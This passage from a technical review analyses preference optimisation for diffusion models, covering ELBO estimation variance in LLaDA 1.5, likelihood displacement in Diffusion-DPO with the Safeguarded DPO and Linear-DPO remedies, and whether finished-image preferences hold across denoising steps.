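$$B_\theta(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\,y_l}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_l, c)\right],$$

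where $l$ is a random number from 1 to $L$ and $y_l$ is the answer with $l$ random tokens masked.

The factor $L/l$ scales the result up from the masked tokens to the whole answer, which can make the estimate from a single draw erratic. If a draw masks one token of a 100-token answer, the estimate is 100 times that token's log-probability. The estimate is about −5 if the network gave the token a probability of 95%, and about −300 if it gave 5%.

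### Variance of the preference score

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, worked out what such errors do to DPO. Their starting point was LLaDA 8B Instruct, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. With hats for estimates from $n$ random maskings, the scaled margin, which they call the preference score, combines four ELBOs:

$$\hat{s} = \beta\big[\hat{B}_\theta(y^w) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y^w)\big] - \beta\big[\hat{B}_\theta(y^l) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y^l)\big].$$

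The score estimate is unbiased. For the loss, Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$|\text{bias}| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}\Big], \qquad V_{\text{pref}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})\big],$$

where $V_{\text{pref}}$ is the variance that the random maskings add to the loss of one pair. A batch of $m$ pairs divides this variance by $m$ but leaves the bias unchanged. Reducing the variance of the score therefore tightens both bounds.

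The bound on the bias is loose. In the last row of the table above, the bound is 4, while the actual bias is 0.94. The bias is also at most an eighth of the variance, because the curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds one quarter. This second bound is 2 in that row, and it shrinks faster than the first as the estimates improve.

This analysis covers only random error. Zhu and colleagues treat the remaining gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood as negligible for a well-trained model.

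Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), has three parts. It takes more draws per ELBO, which lowers the variance in proportion to $1/n$. It also gives every draw its own masking rate. With $n_t$ rates and $n_y$ maskings at each, the variance of one ELBO estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{B}) = \frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_y}{n_t n_y},$$

where $V_t$ is the variance between masking rates and $V_y$ the variance between maskings at the same rate. If both are 8 and there are four draws, four different rates give a variance of 4, while four maskings at one rate give 10.

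Finally, VRPO uses the same maskings for the tuned and the reference model, so the errors in their likelihood estimates tend to move together and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If each estimate has a variance of 100, their difference has a variance of 200 when they are independent, but only 2 when their correlation is 0.99. The paper calls this antithetic sampling, though it is usually called common random numbers.

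### What the extra draws bought

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs, using eight draws per ELBO. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, scored higher than LLaDA on all nine benchmarks they report, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The table below covers four of them: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and Arena-Hard (difficult user requests).

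| Setting | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 draw | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 draws, 1 masking rate | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 draws, 2 masking rates | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 draws, 4 masking rates | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
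| The same, without shared maskings | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 draws, 8 masking rates | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |

On GSM8K, DPO raised the score by 1.5 points with one draw and by 4.7 points with eight. With one draw, the tuned model scored below the untuned one on three of the nine benchmarks (Math, MBPP and MTBench). Random error therefore seems to have removed a good part of DPO's benefit here. Some of the differences are small, though. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 1.8-point difference between one draw and eight is three problems.

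Removing the shared maskings multiplied the variance of the score by about 1,000, but it lowered GSM8K by only 0.8 points and produced the best Arena-Hard result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent maskings may expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation is that the extra noise affects the gradient much less than the score. The reference model is frozen, so its ELBO estimates affect the gradient only through the logistic weight, which always lies between 0 and 1. Without shared maskings, the gradient variance rose about fourfold, to slightly less than its value with one draw. Gradient variance tracks the GSM8K results better than score variance does.

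Using eight draws instead of one takes about eight times as much computation per pair, so the comparison does not hold computation fixed. Zhu and colleagues consider the increase acceptable because the whole stage still used less than 0.5% of the computation for pretraining. The gradient variance fell by a factor of 8.1, but a batch with eight times as many pairs would have reduced this part of the noise about equally and also averaged out differences between pairs. Unlike a larger batch, more draws per pair also reduce bias, but the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from that.

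### A larger model with a single draw

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) converted conventional language models into diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, which generate text in blocks and unmask the tokens within each block. Its DPO stage used 1.5 million pairs, $\beta = 0.1$ and a single draw per ELBO. One pass over these data uses about half as many draws per model as LLaDA 1.5 did, spread over more than four times as many pairs. This can be sensible if pairs are plentiful, but it does not remove the bias.

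The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.18 over 47 benchmarks, close to the 73.60 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a conventional language model. This result does not show that one draw is enough, because Bie and colleagues do not compare the model before and after DPO or vary the number of draws. How much the DPO stage contributed is therefore unknown. Their supervised stage excluded extreme masking rates because these produce noisy gradients with little to learn from. The same restriction in DPO would make estimates from a single draw vary less.

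### Learning from unpaired labels

The noise problem is not specific to pairs. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, train on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. Their method, ELBO-KTO, adapts Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss that moves desirable answers above a baseline and undesirable ones below it. For answer $i$, the estimated improvement over the reference model is $\hat{r}_i = \hat{B}_\theta(y_i) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$, and the loss is

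$$\lambda_i\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta s_i[\hat{r}_i - \hat{b}]\big)\Big),$$

with $s_i = 1$ for desirable answers and $s_i = -1$ for undesirable ones. The weight $\lambda_i$ balances the two classes. The original KTO baseline is a KL divergence, which would be too expensive to estimate here, so Jindal and colleagues use the batch average of $\hat{r}_i$.

The bounds for the KTO loss are like those for LLaDA 1.5, in that the variance of $\hat{r}_i - \hat{b}$ controls both the bias and the variance of the loss. Unlike in LLaDA 1.5, random error can either raise or lower the loss, because the KTO loss curves one way for answers on the correct side of the baseline and the other way for those on the wrong side.

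Jindal and colleagues tuned LLaDA 8B Instruct on two datasets, with eight draws per answer on the smaller one (about 13,500 examples) and four on the larger (61,100 pairs, split into single answers). A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's in 65.9% of comparisons for the smaller dataset and 62.3% for the larger, counting ties as half. LLaDA 1.5 reached 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts, but they point out that the results are not directly comparable, because LLaDA 1.5 was trained on different data, and far more of it.

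The batch-average baseline added between 5.3 and 9.3 percentage points to the win rate across three settings. Jindal and colleagues attribute this gain to more stable updates. Lower variance can explain only a small part of it, because the batches contained eight answers with independent maskings, and by the paper's formula the baseline then removes only one eighth of the variance. The baseline probably helps more by centring the scores where the logistic curve is steep. The experiments do not vary the number of draws, so they do not show how much random error matters for this loss.

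Jindal and colleagues also found that removing desirable examples hurt much more than removing undesirable ones. Earlier work on KTO found the same asymmetry, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the ELBO is a poor tool for lowering an answer's likelihood.

### Bounding penalised answers from above

More draws make the ELBO estimate more precise, but they cannot make a lower bound suitable for pushing likelihood down. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, use a different bound for answers that training should discourage. Their sandwiched policy gradient (SPG) is a reinforcement learning method, so the model generates its own answers during training. Each answer's reward is compared with the average for its prompt. SPG raises the ELBO of answers above the average and lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood of those below it. Up to a constant that does not affect the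 gradient, the upper bound is

$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[w(t)\,\mathbb{1}[y_t^i\ \text{masked}]\;p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, c)^a\Big], \qquad a \ge 1,$$

where $t$ is the masking rate, $w(t)$ its weight, and values of $a$ near 1 give a tighter bound.

Random error also biases the estimate here because the logarithm is outside the expectation. An estimate from a few draws is too low on average and may fall below the bound itself. If the quantity inside the logarithm is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the correct value is log 0.5, or −0.69, while single draws average −1.20. With one draw, the gradient for a masked token is that of its log-probability, as in the ELBO, except for the weight on the masking rate. Wang and colleagues tried a looser bound without this bias, but it performed worse. Their final method averages the upper and lower bounds for penalised answers,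 which also reduces the variance of the gradient.

The table compares four treatments of penalised answers on LLaDA 8B Instruct, giving accuracy in percent, averaged over three answer lengths. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.

| Penalised answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
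| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from penalising bad answers, even with the lower bound, which is the wrong bound for them in theory. On Countdown, the lower bound added 21.6 points and the mixture another 2.8. The case for the mixture is strongest on Sudoku, where it added a further 7.6 points and the lower-bound run improved quickly but levelled off early. On MATH500, the upper bound alone did worse than the lower bound. Wang and colleagues chose the exponent $a$ by test accuracy, which favours the methods that have an exponent to choose, so the smaller differences may be unreliable.

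The choice of maskings sometimes mattered more than the choice of bound. LLaDA's sampler fills in text block by block, so most of the patterns that uniform random masking produces never occur during sampling. When Wang and colleagues drew maskings that resembled those in sampling, Countdown accuracy rose from 45.4% to 69.3% with the upper bound and from 62.8% to 69.9% with the mixture. Image models have a similar mismatch when training draws noisy images from the forward process instead of from the model's own sampling path.

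### What carries over to images

The experiments in all four papers used text, but part of the analysis applies to any surrogate that averages over noise levels. The upward bias in the DPO loss depends only on the shape of the logistic function. The variance formula also holds for Gaussian noise, so with two draws per image, it is better to use two noise levels than two noise samples at one level.

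Diffusion-DPO already gives the tuned and reference models the same noisy image. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the estimated margin is exactly zero for any random draw. Random error appears only as the tuned model moves away from the reference.

The size of that error is harder to infer for images. A denoising error averages over thousands of latent values, which should make it steadier than an estimate based on a few masked words. But the image loss multiplies it by a much larger factor. With a factor of 2,000, an error of 0.002 in the difference between denoising errors changes the scaled margin by 4, as in the last row of the first table. The text experiments cannot show whether errors of that size are common on images. The Inversion-DPO experiments do not separate the effect of averaging over more noise levels from the effect of a more accurate path.

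Wang and colleagues derived their upper bound for tokens that are either masked or visible, so applying it to images would require a new derivation for Gaussian noise. Their results also come from answers that the model had just generated and a program could check, whereas DPO on Pick-a-Pic penalises images that other models made and that users merely liked less.

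## Why can training make the preferred samples worse as well?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when both samples become less likely, as long as the dispreferred sample's log-likelihood drops more. In a diffusion model, this means the denoising error rises on both images, but rises more on the dispreferred one.

### Descent on one image, ascent on the other

Write $e^w$ and $e^l$ for the tuned model's denoising errors on the preferred and dispreferred image, and $s$ for the large factor $\beta T\omega_t$. Let $\Delta = d(x^w_t) - d(x^l_t)$ be the error difference, which is negative when the tuned model has improved more on the preferred image. The gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss is

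$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,\sigma(s\Delta)\,\big(\nabla e^w - \nabla e^l\big)\big].$$

The reference model is frozen, so its errors drop out of the second bracket and affect only the weight $s\,\sigma(s\Delta)$. As Li and colleagues point out in *Linear-DPO*, the rest of the gradient is a weighted form of SFT. Each step does gradient descent on the preferred image's error and gradient ascent on the dispreferred image's, with the same weight on both.

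The descent and ascent halves of the step interfere because one network makes both predictions. Both images have the same prompt and noise level, so the predictions depend on many of the same parameters. A change that worsens the prediction for one image can easily worsen it for the other. If the ascent raises $e^w$ by more than the descent lowers it, the preferred image's error increases overall.

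### No finite margin is enough

For a single pair, the logistic loss keeps falling toward zero as the margin grows. The preferred image can add only a limited amount to the margin, because a well-pretrained model's squared error on it is already close to the lowest achievable. That minimum is above zero because the exact noise cannot be determined from the noisy image. The dispreferred image's error has no upper limit, so it can keep adding to the margin.

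A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows what can follow. Suppose pretraining has left both errors at their minimum, at $\theta = 0$:

$$e^w = 0.15 + \theta^2, \qquad e^l = 0.14 + 2\theta^2.$$

Moving $\theta$ away from 0 makes both predictions worse, but the error difference is $\Delta = -\theta^2$, so the margin widens and the loss falls. The loss is therefore highest at $\theta = 0$, where the preferred error is lowest. With $s = 2{,}000$, moving $\theta$ from 0 to 0.05 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.007, while the preferred error rises from 0.1500 to 0.1525.

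*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) removes the logistic function and the reference model from the flow-matching version of the loss, leaving the preferred velocity error minus the dispreferred one. This signed loss is unbounded below, because it keeps falling if the dispreferred error grows without limit while the preferred error stays bounded. In the one-parameter model it equals $0.01 - \theta^2$, and its gradient gets steeper as the model gets worse. The full loss, however, cannot fall below zero, and its gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 1,000 at the start to 13 at $\theta = 0.05$.

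### Rising errors on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in real training in *Diffusion-SDPO*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each, or almost five passes over the data. The margin widened as intended, but the errors on both the preferred and the dispreferred images tended to rise. Images sampled during training became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. In a longer run, PickScore and HPSv2 rose early, then levelled off or declined, so early training did help.

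DPO has the same problem on language models, where it is called likelihood displacement. It often lowers the log-probability of both answers, but lowers the dispreferred answer's faster. Language models compute log-likelihoods exactly, so the failure doesn't require an intractable likelihood. It is enough that the loss depends only on the difference between the two samples' log-likelihoods and that both log-likelihoods depend on the same parameters.

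In a language model, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability that the preferred and rejected answers lose must go to other answers, which may be harmless paraphrases or something worse than either. In a diffusion model, a rise in an image's denoising error does not prove that its likelihood has fallen, because the gap between the lower bound and the log-likelihood may have widened instead. The artefacts are therefore better evidence of harm than the error curves.

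### Limiting the dispreferred gradient

Fu and colleagues' remedy, safeguarded DPO, reduces the ascent on the dispreferred image whenever it would hurt the preferred one. Write $a = \nabla e^w$ and $b = \nabla e^l$, and give the dispreferred image a weight $\lambda$, which is 1 in plain DPO. A step of size $h$ changes the parameters by $-h(a - \lambda b)$. To first order, the preferred error then changes by

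$$-h\big(\|a\|^2 - \lambda\, a\cdot b\big).$$

If $a \cdot b$ is zero or negative, the ascent leaves the preferred error alone or lowers it, and any weight is safe. If $a \cdot b$ is positive, the preferred error does not rise as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|a\|^2}{a\cdot b}.$$

If $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (2,1)$, then $\|a\|^2 = 1$ and $a\cdot b = 2$, so the preferred error rises when the weight exceeds 0.5. The table lists the first-order changes in units of the step size.

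| Weight on the dispreferred image | Preferred error | Dispreferred error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | −0.9 | −1.75 | −0.85 |
| 0 (SFT) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The first row reproduces the pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where both errors rise and the margin widens. In the lower rows, which add the safeguard, the preferred error falls when the weight is below one third. The dispreferred error falls faster, however, so the margin for this pair narrows, because the safeguard's guarantee covers only the preferred image.

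Computing $a$ and $b$ separately for a large network is expensive. Fu and colleagues replace them with the model's error vectors, $g^w = \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t) - \epsilon$ and $g^l = \epsilon_\theta(x^l_t) - \epsilon$, which training computes anyway:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}.$$

They cap the result at 1 and use 1 whenever $g^w \cdot g^l$ is not positive. The slack $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is meant to compensate for the substitution, since two error vectors can point in different directions while the parameter gradients they produce overlap, or the reverse. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version with the substitution reached a PickScore of 0.2174 and took 184 seconds per training step, while the version with full gradients reached 0.2176 and took 314 seconds. The two versions needed different values of $\mu$ for their weights to agree.

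The guarantee holds only for very small steps. At exactly the permitted weight, the first-order change in the preferred error is zero, so the error's curvature determines whether it rises. In the example, a weight of 0.5 moves the parameters only along the second axis, so the preferred error rises if it curves upward in that direction. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and show that more slack lowers the worst-case effect of curvature. They take the broad range of $\mu$ that works well as a sign that curvature was mild in their runs.

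Practical training differs from the derivation in two other ways. The derivation treats one pair at a time, but a batch sums the gradients of thousands of pairs, so increasing the error on one pair's dispreferred image can still raise the error on another pair's preferred image. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, which changes the direction of the step and therefore the dot product that the bound depends on.

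### What the safeguard gained

Fu and colleagues report that, with the safeguard, the error on the preferred samples dropped early and stayed low. The error on the dispreferred samples also fell, but more slowly, so the margin still widened. The table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.05 |
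| SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.62 |
| DPOP | 0.2144 | 0.2780 | 0.37 |
| DMPO | 0.2131 | 0.2766 | 0.32 |
| DMPO with safeguard | 0.2182 | 0.2848 | 0.71 |
| DSPO | 0.2168 | 0.2837 | 0.65 |
| DSPO with safeguard | 0.2172 | 0.2847 | 0.66 |

DPOP was developed for language models, where it counters likelihood displacement by adding a penalty when a preferred answer's likelihood falls below its value under the reference model. DPOP also helped here, but less than the safeguard did. DMPO is the divergence-minimisation method of Li, Xu and colleagues. DSPO, which matches the model's scores (gradients of log-densities) instead of its likelihoods, already shifts weight toward the preferred image as training proceeds. The safeguard added almost nothing to DSPO, as expected if its benefit comes from restraining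 the ascent.

Fu and colleagues also ran Diffusion-DPO with a smaller dispreferred weight that stayed constant throughout training. This raised PickScore to 0.2158 and HPSv2 to 0.2803, about 63% and 71% of the gains from the adaptive weight. Most of the improvement therefore came from pushing the dispreferred images away less strongly, without adapting the weight to the geometry of each pair.

The slack chosen for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports the same conclusion. It was 0.9, which leaves the dispreferred image a tenth of the weight that the bound allows. Such an update is close to SFT, and SFT alone did slightly better than safeguarded Diffusion-DPO on HPSv2 and ImageReward. SDXL is a better test of whether the dispreferred images still contribute anything, because SFT lowered every score there. Safeguarded Diffusion-DPO, with a slack of 0.6, raised ImageReward from 0.90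 to 1.03, though plain Diffusion-DPO reached 1.02.

The size of the gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is somewhat uncertain. Fu and colleagues evaluated the released models of existing methods where available, so the Diffusion-DPO row may reflect a different training run as well as a different loss. They also show how the scores depend on the slack using the same HPSv2 prompts as the table. Serious overfitting to those prompts is unlikely, because the scores change little over a wide range of slack values.

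### Collapse on FLUX

The worst damage occurred on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow-matching model. Fu and colleagues trained it on their own set of 186,000 preference pairs, with $\beta = 1{,}000$ and a batch size of 512, and evaluated it on Pick-a-Pic prompts and GenEval.

| Training | Learning rate | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.66 | 0.2252 | 0.99 |
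| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-5}$ | 0.23 | 0.1998 | −0.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 0.66 | 0.2253 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | $10^{-5}$ | 0.71 | 0.2314 | 1.11 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model's ability to follow prompts at the higher learning rate and barely changed the model at a hundredth of that rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that the plain method tends to change large flow-matching models either too much or too little, whereas the safeguard allows a high learning rate.

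The experiment does not establish that dilemma, because Fu and colleagues report no learning rate between the two extremes. It shows that the loss can cause a collapse at a high learning rate, but other runs on large models suggest that this is not typical. When Lu and colleagues tuned FLUX with Diffusion-DPO on other data, its GenEval score barely changed. In Fu and colleagues' own run on Ovis-U1, a model with 3.6 billion parameters that generates and edits images, Diffusion-DPO lowered GenEval only from 0.89 to 0.88.

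The safeguard's settings on FLUX are hard to reconcile with its derivation. Fu and colleagues set the slack to 0.99 by hand, and the resulting weight was typically about 0.1, which implies a bound of about 10 before the slack is applied. Plain DPO uses a weight of 1, well inside that bound, yet it collapsed. Averaging over pairs with very different weights could explain part of the discrepancy. Otherwise, the error vectors were a poor guide to the parameter gradients on this model, and the slack provided most of the protection.

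### How strong should the repulsion be?

Han and colleagues directly varied the weight on the dispreferred images, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model generated 16 images per prompt, and the images with the highest and lowest GenEval scores became the preferred and dispreferred samples. One set of runs minimised the signed loss with a negative weight on the dispreferred error, without a logistic function or a reference model.

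They compare this subtraction with their own objective, FlowCPO, which adds two squared errors and so cannot fall below zero. It uses $v_{\text{old}}$, the velocity prediction of a second network whose parameters are a moving average of the tuned model's recent parameters. With $v^w$ and $v^l$ for the true velocities of the two noisy images, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(1-\kappa)v_{\text{old}} + \kappa v_\theta - v^w\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(1+\kappa)v_{\text{old}} - \kappa v_\theta - v^l\big\|^2,$$

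where the model makes its predictions on the preferred image in the first term and on the dispreferred image in the second. The expression $(1+\kappa)v_{\text{old}} - \kappa v_\theta$ is a mirror image of the tuned model's prediction, reflected about the average. For the mirror image to fit the dispreferred image better, the tuned model's own prediction has to move the other way.

Suppose $\kappa = 1$, the old prediction $v_{\text{old}}$ is 0 and the true velocity of the dispreferred image is 1. The mirrored prediction is then $-v_\theta$, which fits perfectly at $v_\theta = -1$. The repulsion stops there, whereas the signed loss would push the prediction toward minus infinity. But $v_{\text{old}}$ comes from an average that follows the tuned model. Once $v_{\text{old}}$ reaches −1, the mirrored prediction becomes $-2 - v_\theta$, which fits perfectly at $v_\theta = -3$.

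Han and colleagues prove that at $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, their loss equals the signed loss plus $2\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}\|^2$ on the dispreferred images, up to a constant. The extra term penalises rapid change but does not keep the model near its starting point.

The table gives results at a guidance scale of 3.0. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling by contrasting predictions made with and without the prompt. PickScore values are multiplied by 100.

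| Dispreferred images | Weight | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 0.72 | 22.50 | 1.03 |
| Subtracted error | −0.1 | 0.77 | 22.48 | 1.07 |
| Subtracted error | −1 | 0.70 | 21.39 | −0.28 |
| Subtracted error | −10 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| Mirrored, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.1 | 0.78 | 22.41 | 1.04 |
| Mirrored, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.84 | 22.20 | 1.01 |
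| Mirrored, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 10 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

Mild repulsion from the dispreferred images raised GenEval by 0.05 and barely lowered other scores, so those images contain useful information. At a weight of −1, where the errors on preferred and dispreferred images count equally, most scores fell. This agrees with the constant-weight run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where a reduced weight worked better than the full one.

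At a weight of 0.1, subtraction and mirroring gave nearly the same results. The form of the loss began to matter at full weight, where mirroring produced the best GenEval score but lowered PickScore by 0.3 relative to training on the preferred images alone. Both versions failed at a weight of 10, and Han and colleagues note that a loss bounded below does not guarantee stable training. A plausible reason is that the mirror moves during training, so if the second term dominates, its point of perfect fit keeps moving away as the average catches up.

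The signed loss also gave worse results than the full FlowDPO loss. On pairs selected in the same way and at the same guidance scale, the signed loss scored 0.70 on GenEval and −0.28 on ImageReward, while full FlowDPO scored 0.81 and 1.08. Both losses give the two errors equal weight, but full FlowDPO multiplies both errors by the logistic factor, which shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly. The reference model affects the gradient only through that factor. The difference in scores therefore suggests that the shrinking weight is important for limiting the damage, although one method's settings may also have suited the task better than the other's.

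### The opposite complaint

In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues argue that the logistic loss shrinks the gradient too early. Preference training for a language model can stop once the better answer is clearly ahead, they reason, but an image model learns by regression and needs many small corrections to refine details. Under the logistic loss, the model quickly separates most pairs, and the gradient disappears before the images have become much better. They call this pseudo-convergence.

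Their argument depends on the size of $s$, for which they give 2,500 as an example. The table compares the original weight with their replacement at the same scale. The percentages are relative to the weight at zero margin.

| Error difference $\Delta$ | Original weight | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 (100%) | 0.50 (100%) |
| −0.0005 | 557 (45%) | 0.25 (50%) |
| −0.001 | 190 (15%) | 0.01 (2%) |
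| −0.002 | 17 (1.3%) | 0.01 (2%) |
| −0.004 | 0.1 (0.01%) | 0.01 (2%) |

An improvement in the fourth decimal place of the denoising error is enough to halve a pair's influence. Since the estimate comes from one noise level and one noise draw, the same pair can have a weight near 1,250 at one step and near zero at another. Li and colleagues note that the updates are volatile too, because $s$ also multiplies the whole gradient. Distinguishing pairs more sharply therefore makes the updates larger, and earlier methods needed learning rates around $10^{-8}$ and gradient clipping to stay stable.

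Linear-DPO makes three changes. It removes the factor $s$ in front of the weight, so that the weight never exceeds 1 and the learning rate from SFT can stay as it is. It replaces the logistic curve with a clipped straight line,

$$\min\big(1,\ \max(\eta,\ 0.5 + 0.2\,s\Delta)\big),$$

where the floor $\eta$ is 0.01 in the best setting. It also replaces the frozen reference with a moving average of the tuned model.

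Li and colleagues' description of the straight line as more sustained than the logistic curve is only partly true when both have the same scale. As the table shows, the linear weight has already reached its floor at −0.001, where the logistic weight still has 15% of its initial value. The floor becomes the larger of the two, in relative terms, only near −0.002. The floor and the moving reference together sustain the training. As the reference catches up with the tuned model, the measured margin shrinks and the weight rises back toward 0.5.

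Linear-DPO made large gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, it raised ImageReward from 0.10 to 0.81, while SFT reached 0.63 and Diffusion-DPO reached 0.31. It raised PickScore from 0.2075 to 0.2177, about 2.3 times Diffusion-DPO's increase. On SDXL, however, Linear-DPO barely beat Diffusion-DPO, with a PickScore of 0.2283 against 0.2271. Their scores on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, were nearly equal on the same prompts, at 7.162 and 7.157. If early fading were the main obstacle to training image models, Linear-DPO would probably have made a larger gain on SDXL as well.

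Li and colleagues report competitive win rates for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, as scored by HPSv3. The training pairs came from the dataset released with HPSv3, so these scores are not independent of the training data.

They tested the components with PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5's usual data, Pick-a-Pic. The straight line did better than three curved alternatives, one of which was the logistic curve. A small floor beat no floor, but a large one hurt, which they attribute to over-optimisation. For the moving reference, the decay rate $\gamma$ sets how much of the old average survives each step:

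- At 0.9 and 0.99, when the average looks back over roughly 10 and 100 steps, the results were worse than with a frozen reference.
- At 0.995, or roughly 200 steps, they were best.
- At 0.999, or roughly 1,000 steps, the benefit was smaller.

If the reference model closely follows the model being trained, the measured margin stays near zero, so every pair keeps a substantial weight however far the model has moved from its starting point. Training then resembles the signed loss. If unchecked ascent is harmful, we would expect the poor results seen at 0.9 and 0.99.

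### Can both diagnoses hold?

The gradient is a weight multiplied by a direction. Li and colleagues object to how the weight changes during training, and Fu and colleagues object to the direction, which does not depend on the weight. Both problems can occur in the same run. In that case, pairs that the model already ranks correctly contribute almost nothing, while the remaining pairs have large weights and push the parameters in directions that make the preferred images worse.

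This also helps explain how a model can collapse under a loss whose gradient fades. The gradient fades for each pair separately, and a damaged model can get new pairs wrong, which restores their weight in the gradient. Adam-family optimizers add to the problem because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the steps hardly get smaller when all gradients shrink together.

The remedies are harder to reconcile. Linear-DPO keeps the ascent as strong as the descent and uses a floor to prevent either from stopping. If Fu and colleagues are right, this should eventually raise the error on the preferred images. A large floor and a fast-moving reference both do harm, and the signed loss with equal weights did poorly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which all supports their account. Yet Linear-DPO clearly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its bounded weights may prevent the largest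 harmful steps, and a floor of 0.01 may be too low to do much damage during the run.

Li and colleagues do not report the decisive measurement, the error on preferred samples. They plot how often the tuned model ranks the training pairs correctly, which depends only on the margin, so their curves would look the same whether the preferred error rose or fell. They cite Safeguarded DPO but do not include it as a baseline. Their published scores cannot be compared directly with those of Fu and colleagues either, because the two papers report different scores for the same untuned model. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an ImageReward of −0.14 in Fu and colleagues' tables and 0.10 in Li and colleagues'.

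## Does a judgement of two finished images hold for every step and every region?

A person who labels a Pick-a-Pic pair sees two finished images and makes one choice. Diffusion-DPO applies that choice at every noise level sampled during training and at every location in the image. Liu and colleagues call the assumption that preferences stay constant across denoising steps a key limitation of the method.

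The path loss does not need the judgement to hold at every step, because a pair with scaled margins of 3 at one step and −1 at another still counts as correctly ranked. Diffusion-DPO gives every step its own logistic loss, so the step at −1 has a large loss and training pushes it to agree with the label. Locations within an image still share one logistic function, but the label applies to all of them equally.

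### What survives the noise

Suppose a noisy image is 0.1 times the clean image plus noise with a standard deviation close to 1. If two clean images differ by 1 at a single location, their noisy versions differ by only 0.1, which the noise hides. Averaging over 1,000 neighbouring values reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.03, so a difference that covers a large area is still detectable. This is why the sampler determines the layout in its early, noisy steps and the texture in its late ones.

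A preference label for two finished images can be right about the layout but wrong about the details. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan et al., 2024) shows two images of a cat jumping on a dog. The preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges with the dog's body. At low noise levels, training on this label pushes the model toward the worse details. The paper does not estimate how often this happens, because labelling aesthetic quality separately from layout is difficult.

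At very high noise levels the two images are nearly indistinguishable, so the model can learn very little from the label. Reweighting the noise levels can reduce the influence of these levels, but it cannot correct a label that is wrong at a particular level.

### Can the order reverse along the way?

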